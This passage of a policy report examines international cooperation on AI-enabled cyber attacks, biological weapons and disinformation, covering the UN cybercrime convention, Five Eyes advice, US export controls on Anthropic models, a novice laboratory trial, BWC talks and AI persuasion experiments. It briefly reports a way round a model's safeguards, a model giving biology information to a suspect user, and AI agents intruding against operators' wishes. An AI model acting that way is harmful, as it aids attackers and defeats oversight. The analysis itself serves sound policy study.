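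The convention does not mention AI either, but it mostly covers AI-enabled attacks anyway, because a gang that uses ARTEX to rob a bank commits the same offence as one that types every command itself. The convention would help most in this kind of case, where the victims, suspects and server logs are in different countries and all the governments want a conviction. It would help little against GTG-1002, because Anthropic's account implies that China would have to hand over evidence against its own operatives.

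The convention's offences also require intent, so if an AI agent breaks into a network against its operator's wishes, prosecutors may have nobody to charge with the intrusion itself. Technology companies and human rights groups have objected that governments could use the convention for surveillance or to prosecute well-meaning security researchers. The risk to researchers matters more now that they use AI to look for flaws in other people's software.

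### Joint advisories and the statement of June 2026

National cyber agencies can act faster than the UN because they only have to agree on technical advice. In November 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines on building secure AI systems. The guidelines cover how to protect AI systems from attack but do not address attackers who use AI.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, made their first broad statement on the second problem on 22 June 2026. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. They urged organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with outdated equipment, restrict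 access and rehearse their response to a breach.

The statement is not binding. The agencies addressed it to company leaders and made no new promises to each other, such as a deadline for sharing warnings or a common format for reporting AI-enabled attacks. They also conceded that the actions they recommended were not new. Such a statement is useful if it persuades boards to fund work that their security staff already wanted to do, but nobody has shown how many boards have done so.

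*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), an announcement by New Zealand's NCSC, said the agency was using frontier models, working with their providers and talking to vendors that had tested them. It told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in flaws and incidents.

When ARTEX spread, governments mostly warned their own organisations separately. The FBI issued a notice on 13 November, and eight days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warned about ARTEX and similar programs. India also issued a warning. A company with offices in all three countries therefore had to read three documents, although the agencies may well have exchanged information in private.

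| Instrument | Does it name AI? | What it obliges | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | No | Nothing legally | A common standard for judging states' conduct |
| Global Mechanism, agreed 2025 | The report that set it up does | Nothing legally | A permanent forum, with a directory of contacts |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | No | Criminal laws and help with evidence, once in force | A legal basis for cooperation between parties |
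| Guidelines on secure AI systems, 2023 | Yes, as something to protect | Nothing | Technical advice from agencies in 18 countries |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Yes, as a tool of attack and defence | Nothing | Advice to company leaders |

The same month, the G7 leaders asked their cyber expert group to share more information, also on a voluntary basis. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September covers only those two countries. Burnham has said that Britain will put AI at the top of the agenda when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will push for international safeguards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan.

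### Who could use Mythos?

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model and Project Glasswing together on 7 April 2026. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes Glasswing as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. The project was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

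Britain had the clearest access of any government. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment and later received the newer version, which let it show that a model can improve considerably without a new name or a public launch. AISI's access was for evaluation, while the Government Cyber Coordination Centre leads Britain's work on using models to protect networks and is exploring how frontier AI could defend public bodies. New Zealand's agency said it had access to frontier models but did not name them.

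All of this access depended on the consent of the developer and, as became clear in June, of the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors: Fable 5, which was widely available to the public, and Mythos 5, which it mostly restricted to vetted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national. According to DW, the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

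The government gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). If so, there was a case for acting quickly, because any criminal with an account can use a public model with cyber skills and broken safeguards.

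Nationality was still a poor criterion for access. As worded, the order would have let a malicious American user keep access while removing it from a British tester or a New Zealand network defender. It also covered Mythos 5, which was not open to public sign-up. Withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone until Anthropic had repaired the model's safeguards would have dealt with the reported problem more directly.

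The Five Eyes agencies published their statement on the tenth day of the suspension. The agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, told defenders that they must use AI because their adversaries already did. At the time, the US government's order barred nationals of the other four countries from two of the leading models. Nothing suggests that the agencies meant to criticise the order, but the timing shows that close cooperation on advice did not protect the partners' access to models.

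The United States lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but the legal precedent remained. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. A foreign hospital or electricity company that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

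British testing of American models continued after the episode. The December results came from OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, a more sensitive form of access than ordinary customers get. This suggests that a trusted institute can keep its access even when the wider rules are unsettled, though this does not help countries without such an institute.

### Does wider access help defenders more than attackers?

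Anthropic argues that defenders need the same abilities that attackers exploit, and it used Claude to analyse the data from its own investigation of GTG-1002. There is good general reason to expect defenders to gain more, because an attacker can use a flaw only until somebody notices it, while a defender who finds it first can remove it for everyone. The software's maker also knows the code better than an outsider does.

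The usual reply is that after a flaw is found, the maker still has to write and test an update, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Attackers also learn from the update's announcement that the old version has a weakness. If they need E days from the announcement to build a working attack, and an organisation needs P days to install the update, the organisation is exposed for P − E days if P is larger than E.

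In a hypothetical example, attackers need 30 days to exploit a software flaw and a hospital takes 40 days to install the update that fixes it, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days and the hospital's time stays the same, the exposure rises to 37 days. If the hospital also uses AI and halves its time to 20 days, it is still exposed for 17 days, which is longer than before because the attackers saved 27 days and the hospital saved only 20. AI may also find more flaws, leaving the same staff with more updates to install.

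The agencies' advice supports the reply. The Five Eyes statement warns that delay is especially dangerous for operational systems with long update cycles. In December the NCSC told organisations to identify and fix weaknesses "within hours, not days", which few organisations with old equipment can do.

How long defenders can keep a head start depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have reached similar skills between August and November 2026. This is only an illustration, since AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos made.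 Access rules also can't be based on the assumption that attackers need the best model, because those who used ARTEX mostly chose cheap models over the most capable ones.

Restricting the strongest models for a few months therefore makes sense if defenders use the time, and the case for early access is strongest for software makers that can update their products automatically. A browser company with early access can fix a flaw for hundreds of millions of people before most of them hear of it. Giving access to defenders in other countries would also help, because software made in one country is used in others. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains in cyber skill are not limited to one developer's models, so a government that shuts its allies out of one model does little to improve safety.

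A better tool for finding flaws makes much less difference to organisations that cannot update their systems. A power plant may have to wait for planned maintenance, and a hospital scanner may run on software that its maker no longer supports. Haigh advised taking legacy systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly, but replacing them costs money, which no cyber agreement so far provides.

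## What has cooperation on AI-enabled biological weapons achieved?

Governments have made no agreement specifically about AI and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans all biological weapons, including any made with AI's help, but it gives governments no way to check whether others obey it. By August 2026 its members had agreed on much of the text for a scientific advisory body that could study AI. The evidence on the danger is uncertain. In the largest laboratory trial, novices who used mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than novices who used the internet alone, but so few people completed it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

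### The trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks teaching themselves five tasks. Together the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

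The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off during the trial. The trial therefore measured what people could learn from the models without those classifiers, rather than what an ordinary customer could learn.

The main outcome was completion of three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

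The other results mostly favoured the AI group. Cells were successfully grown by 68.8 per cent of people in that group and 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. This analysis is more sensitive than comparing four successes with five, but the researchers chose it after learning that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

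When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual rates were lower, and the researchers calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

Participants were given materials and a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted the five tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. Someone who passed all five would still have been far from having a weapon. The trial's success rates therefore probably overstate how well a novice working alone would do. But the trial didn't measure how much AI would help with the parts it left out.

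The models were also well over a year old by December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. How quickly the results go out of date depends on why participants failed. If they lacked manual skill, a more knowledgeable chatbot would not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching somebody do the work matters.

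However, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were also frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. More accurate models could remove that obstacle even if users' manual skills stayed the same.

The participants were also novices, who often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may benefit more from the same models, so the result gives little reassurance about a group that already employs biologists.

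The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the main result.

### What developers decided about their own models

Developers had to choose safeguards before this evidence existed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July, and neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous.

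Anthropic went further in June 2026, writing in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The trial does not contradict either judgement, because it tested older models and people with no resources or training.

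A company that sets its own threshold can also decide whether its model has crossed it. Governments never produced the shared thresholds that ministers planned at the Seoul summit, and the Network's joint exercises did not cover biology.

Neither international scientific report establishes how large the biological risk is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out before the trial. The UN panel later found that AI lowers the expertise people need, but that is consistent with AI helping novices modestly and experts more.

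### Chatbots and biological design tools

The trial tested chatbots, which explain things to people. Biological design tools are a different kind of AI model, trained on biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures to produce new designs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) describes language models as a source of technical guidance, and design tools as a way to create new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism.

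A chatbot might let more people attempt what experts can already do, while a biological design tool might let experts make something new. A trial that measures how much AI helps novices is a sensible test of the first risk but not of the second.

AI design tools advanced visibly in August 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon* summarises a study in *Science* in which Samuel King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural one. This could be valuable in medicine. In an accompanying commentary, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it does not".

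The study shows that AI can design a whole working virus, but not that it can design one that infects people. The researchers were also specialists with a laboratory to test their designs. The distinction between the two kinds of tool may become less useful, because an AI agent could run a design tool for a user who does not understand it.

Most company policies for chatbots do not fit biological design tools well. Many of these tools are open-weight models, so nobody can filter requests or ban an account. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, argues that the risk from open-source biological models is not specific to any one state and could therefore lead rivals to cooperate. RAND has developed a graded risk scale for design tools, which could help governments restrict only the most dangerous ones. The Bletchley Declaration covers such tools, but no later summit set up a programme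 based on that part of the text.

### What the BWC bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to The Washington Times (2025). It prohibits states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. Whether something counts as a weapon depends on its purpose rather than on a fixed list of germs, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous virus that a weapons programme may not.

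*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that this definition lets the ban adapt to new technology. The ban covers a virus intended as a weapon whether an AI model designed it or it came from nature. The convention also requires each member to prevent prohibited activity on its own territory, by terrorists as well as officials.

The same definition makes the ban hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, depending on its owner's intent. According to the journal Georgetown Security Studies Review, states also don't want outsiders in laboratories that hold commercial secrets or do biodefence work. A laboratory can also clean up before inspectors arrive.

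In the 1990s, governments tried to negotiate binding checks on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The attempt collapsed in 2001 after the United States refused to support the proposal (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Since then, the convention's members have relied mainly on voluntary reports about their laboratories and activities. A small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, helps them but has no power to inspect anything.

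### The Working Group and its August 2026 session

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include scientific developments, transparency and verification. It decides by consensus, so any one government can block the result. It must report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

Members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. The December session ended without a final report, so the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, called another for February 2026 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). At that session the Russian delegation described the work as only a first reading of the text, which Meyer firmly rejected (CBW Events, 2026).

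The ninth session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. Meyer opened it by citing the AI-designed viruses and warned that such capabilities might outpace governments' ability to prevent their misuse. Delegates spent most of the week on the wording of a draft report whose proposals cover much more than AI.

The secretariat marked text in green if delegates had formally agreed to it, and in yellow if they had agreed to it only in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that 90.6 per cent of the text was green by the second morning. By the end of the session, 93.5 per cent was green or yellow. Because the second figure includes yellow text, comparing it with the first does not show how much progress delegates made that week. On the first day, several delegations declined to confirm yellow text that they had accepted in private.

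Even green text is provisional, since states can withdraw their agreement if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections at earlier sessions, but in August the United States objected too. It questioned wording about legally binding verification, opposed letting donors other than member states pay into a fund for poorer countries, and proposed removing a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists that China favours.

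Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie reports that some individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious candidate.

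The Working Group was due to hold its tenth session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. These were the last five days it had to complete its report. Meyer wanted members to design the decisions so that the 2027 conference could put them into effect immediately. Otherwise, some might have to wait for the next Review Conference, in 2032.

### The proposed scientific advisory body

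For cooperation on AI, the most useful part of the draft is a standing body to advise members on science and technology. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an October 2025 version that delegates have since revised, describes three parts:

- a Review Group, to which every member state may nominate one expert
- a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, drawn from the Review Group
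- temporary groups for narrow technical questions

The Review Group would make a first assessment and pass it to the smaller committee. The experts would serve as individuals and could advise on risks, benefits and national rules, but would not make policy. The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the yearly meeting of members could assign topics within them. Any government could therefore block a theme such as AI in biology by objecting to it.

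In August delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to member states every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Annual reports would suit a fast-moving subject much better than one report every five years. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, counts the schedule among the session's measurable gains.

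The body would still have little time. Under the October draft, the Review Group would meet for four days a year and the committee for six. The whole secretariat would grow from four people to seven. A temporary group might produce a useful paper on design tools, but its experts could not test frontier models and would depend on companies, AI institutes and published research.

At an event during the August session, speakers discussed the 25-member scientific board of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), they considered it legitimate, and often more useful, to record experts' disagreements openly. This matters for AI because experts disagree about how much AI changes the threat. The October draft would require the Review Group to adopt its yearly review by consensus but include minority views. The International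 Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for such a review group to be independent and free to bring in outside expertise.

### The dispute over transfer controls

The Biological Weapons Convention gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but it also forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves when a sale is too risky. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, which they may see as economic sanctions rather than security measures.

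Governments have argued about this for decades, and it was probably the hardest issue of the August session. India and Norway led small-group talks on it. Delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said, but they left one part of it unresolved.

The dispute could one day affect AI tools. If members gained a stronger right to challenge export refusals, a country might use it to demand access to a biological design tool. If exporters kept full discretion, poorer countries might fear being denied medical technology on security grounds. The same suspicion has affected the wider debate about AI safety.

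### The American plan for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, including by pioneering an AI verification system. The offer was striking because the United States' refusal had ended the earlier negotiations.

Trump's speech was also very short on detail. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* found no official text of it on the websites of the White House, the State Department or the US mission to the UN. The available transcripts mix prepared and improvised remarks, so other parts of the government may not have approved everything Trump said. Fluegel advised members of the Biological Weapons Convention to spend less time on the details and more on using the unexpected political opportunity.

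AI could help with some parts of verification, such as comparing the reports governments submit, identifying inconsistencies, or analysing information from outside a laboratory. According to UNIDIR, researchers in Hamburg are exploring whether an AI model can detect when a factory has replaced its usual bacterial strain, without revealing the company's confidential methods. That work is at an early stage.

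Inspectors could use an unusual result from these AI tools to decide where to look, but governments would still have to agree on who may visit the site and what counts as proof. The Georgetown journal argues that AI should support human judgement and never decide by itself whether a state has broken the treaty. Such verification would also mainly cover laboratories and factories, so it could easily miss an individual who uses a chatbot at home.

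CBW Events' reports of the August 2026 session do not mention an American AI system. The October 2025 draft proposes another working group on verification. The group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations and investigations of suspected breaches, and report by the 2032 conference. Even if members agree to create the group, a working verification system is many years away.

### Export controls, resolution 1540 and DNA screening

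Other international arrangements control the materials, equipment and technical knowledge that a weapons maker would need. Governments and industry did not design them for AI models.

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. Its members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. China and Russia are not members. The lists cover some technology and software as well as pathogens and equipment. But the group's rules exempt information in the public domain, so published model weights would probably not be controlled unless members changed the rules.

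Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. Members must also control related materials, including technology. The required laws cover a person who uses a chatbot to pursue such a weapon. The resolution does not specify what a developer's model may answer, and each state decides how to carry out its duties.

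DNA screening is the most practical of the three. Screening means that a company selling custom DNA checks the requested sequence and the customer before filling an order. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism and a map of the suppliers' market. UNIDIR reports that these give companies a basis for checking orders across more than fifty sets of rules. The United States has imposed new rules on synthetic DNA orders, but biosecurity experts gave them only qualified praise, according to *Science*.

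| Channel | Who must comply | Does it reach model weights? | Does it reach a model's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 189 member states | Only if a state uses or supplies them for a weapons programme | Only as part of prohibited help with a weapon |
| Australia Group | Exporters, under members' national laws | Not clearly; published weights are probably exempt | Possibly, if the answer contains controlled technology that is not public |
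| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Only if a treaty, export arrangement or national list covers them | It covers the person who seeks a weapon, not what a model may say |
| DNA screening | Suppliers, where law or company policy requires it | No | No, but it can stop an order that follows from the advice |

DNA screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to control AI. Its weakness is that suppliers have traditionally compared orders with known dangerous sequences, while design tools can produce new ones. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense therefore calls for "adaptive" screening that keeps up with AI.

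Developers and national law mostly govern model weights and the advice models give. A state can use its own export controls to restrict access to a closed model, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but no international rule required those restrictions or set their conditions.

### How far does AI change the threat?

James Lewis, an American technology policy specialist, thinks calls for a new agreement misjudge the problem. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. They act unpredictably and may infect the attacker's own side. AI can help people design more sophisticated weapons, but he thinks it does not remove the practical difficulties of using them or the reasons not to. He also doubts that rival powers see enough of a shared threat to negotiate, and would rather ask what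 existing agreements such as the BWC need.

His point about use is strong for governments, which have other weapons that are faster and easier to control, but weaker for a small group that does not care whether it survives. His claim that the weapons are easy to make fits large state programmes better than amateurs, since very few participants in the trial could produce even a harmless virus in a well-equipped laboratory. He also says attackers have used biological weapons only twice, in a salad bar and a subway car. That leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, and Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War.

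NTI drew the opposite conclusion a few weeks later. Nathan Paxton's *Trump-Xi Summit*, which NTI published on 24 September 2026, urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons immediately. It cited a new Anthropic report that for the first time documented misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon, and a Google report about one user who had tried to create a guide to making one. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude gave the user information because the research also had legitimate uses.

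These cases show that some people try to get AI help with biological weapons and that safeguards do not stop every worrying request, but not that anybody came close to a working weapon. Companies can find it very hard to tell a dangerous user from a legitimate scientist.

Paxton's main concern, which does not depend on such cases, is that the AI race will change what governments believe about each other. He agrees that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable. But if American leaders talk about an overwhelming AI advantage and try to keep China from sharing in it, Chinese leaders may suspect that the United States also has offensive biological plans. Each side could then treat the other's defensive research as a threat and expand its own, even if AI had added little to the weapons either could make.

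Lewis and Paxton therefore disagree less about the weapons than about what could change governments' minds. Lewis sees lasting reasons for restraint, while Paxton thinks fear of a rival could outweigh them. History partly supports both views. States have rarely used biological weapons, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining the BWC.

If Paxton is right, Washington and Beijing need to reassure each other, which testing chatbots cannot do. They could use their new AI dialogue to discuss biological risks. If novices are the greater danger, DNA screening and model safeguards matter more. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures under the BWC must cover the full range of threats, from AI-enabled risks to attacks on agriculture.

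*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, identifying who caused them and responding. Hospitals also need early detection and a quick supply of treatments for natural epidemics, so both are worth paying for even if AI turns out to add little to the danger of biological weapons.

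## What has cooperation on AI-enabled disinformation achieved?

Governments have jointly exposed and monitored some foreign influence campaigns, but they have no shared definition of disinformation and no joint test of what AI adds to it. Cooperation has shrunk since 2025, when the United States closed its main office for this work and ended its agreements with European partners. The evidence on the danger is mixed. In experiments, AI models changed people's political views more than champion debaters did, but much of the AI-assisted material that governments tracked in real elections attracted little attention.

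### From persuasive text to large-scale harm

An influence campaign has to succeed at five steps to do serious harm. Its organisers have to produce material, choose a target audience and distribute the material to that audience. People in the audience then have to believe the material, and enough of them have to act on it, for example by changing their vote or refusing a vaccine.

Suppose a campaign draws 1 per cent of an electorate of 3 million into a conversation and changes the vote of 2 in every 100 of them. It moves 600 votes from one candidate to the other, which shifts the margin by 1,200. Doubling either the number of voters reached or the persuasiveness of the conversations would double that shift.

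AI clearly helps disinformation campaigns produce content, since they already use it for voice-overs, images and video. Experiments show that it can also influence beliefs and one small action, donating to charity. There is much less evidence that AI has helped campaigns choose better targets or reach more people. The United Nations panel writes that AI agents could coordinate, infiltrate online communities and fabricate a consensus, but this describes what is possible rather than what has been measured.

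### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on how AI affects belief. Researchers at Britain's AISI, Oxford and two other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 people. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows, in points on the scale, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further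 AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
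| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI models in their own experiment. By that measure, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. All the groups except the random workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the models had to write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, they lost their lead over the coached debaters. They also made far fewer factual claims under these limits, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

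The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at noticing when their partner was wrong. A campaign may therefore lose little persuasive power by lying. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not instruct some models to lie and others to be accurate. The result also suggests that platforms could defend against such campaigns by limiting the length and speed of automated messages, whichever model wrote them, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this on a real platform.

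The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to Save the Children. People could give any part of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

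The participants had also agreed to a long conversation and were paid for it. A real campaign has to find people willing to talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. They did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, which matters because many people now talk to chatbots every week.

Other governments can check the study's statistics but not most of its conversations. AISI does not let researchers share full transcripts with third parties, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts marked with persuasion results could help someone train a more persuasive model. The researchers published 24 examples and the measurements they took from the rest.

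### What happened in real elections

Moldova held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 countries and their partners respond to foreign interference, monitored the campaign in consultation with the Moldovan government. Its analysts found more than 450 pieces of manipulative content that they linked with high confidence to known Russian operations. Much of it attacked President Maia Sandu and the governing party, PAS.

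| Operation | Use of AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Overload | A mocking music video and a fake video of Western leaders alleging fraud | No overall figure |
| Operation Undercut | Voice-overs and images | Little engagement, despite many posts |
| Storm-1516 | Videos that were probably AI-generated | Over a million views at times; at least five million for one video |
| Portal Kombat | Probably used to help write content for at least 193 websites | Very little genuine engagement, despite hundreds of posts a day |

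Producing content easily was not enough to attract an audience. Operation Undercut could rebuild its network on X within 24 hours of losing it, yet few people engaged with its posts. Storm-1516 published less but reached far more people through fake local news sites and networks of X accounts, some of them verified. AI may have helped it make videos, but the monitoring does not show that AI caused them to spread.

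The English version of a video that claimed to show people destroying opposition ballots received five million views, but it may have had little effect on the vote, since many of its viewers probably could not vote in Moldova. PAS kept its majority. PACE's *Moldova's parliamentary elections were competitive but campaign marred by cyberattacks, illegal funding* reports that international observers judged the election competitive but also found serious foreign interference and widespread disinformation. This does not prove that the disinformation campaign failed, because nobody measured how people would have voted without it.

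Other governments reported similar results for their own 2025 elections. According to the annual report of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, Germany found that Russian operations "generated little reach", and a Canadian panel concluded that no incident it detected had a material impact. Australia's task force found no interference that compromised the country's election. These judgements cover only what officials detected, and governments have an interest in reassuring voters.

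### What the two scientific reports conclude

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. The United Nations panel went further five months later and wrote that AI-generated deepfakes had "heavily influenced" elections. In that passage, the panel does not name the elections or say how anyone measured the influence, so the claim is weak evidence against the more modest findings from Moldova and Germany.

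The panel is more precise about persuasion, reporting that further training can increase a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. It also found that 15 to 40 per cent of the claims from optimised models were likely misinformation, and that false claims persuaded as well as true ones. The first two figures match an earlier study that Hackenburg led, published in *Science* in 2025, so the panel's findings and the 2026 experiments are not fully independent evidence.

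Both reports came out before the September follow-up, so neither could take into account how far the effects had faded after several months.

### Why governments agree less about disinformation

Governments do not agree on what they are trying to stop. Disinformation usually means false content spread deliberately. Foreign information manipulation, the term that the G7 and the EU use, is about who runs a campaign and whether they deceive people about it. It covers a foreign agency that spreads a genuine leaked document through fake accounts, but not a politician who lies to voters at home. The UN prefers "information integrity", a broader term that also covers the health of the media.

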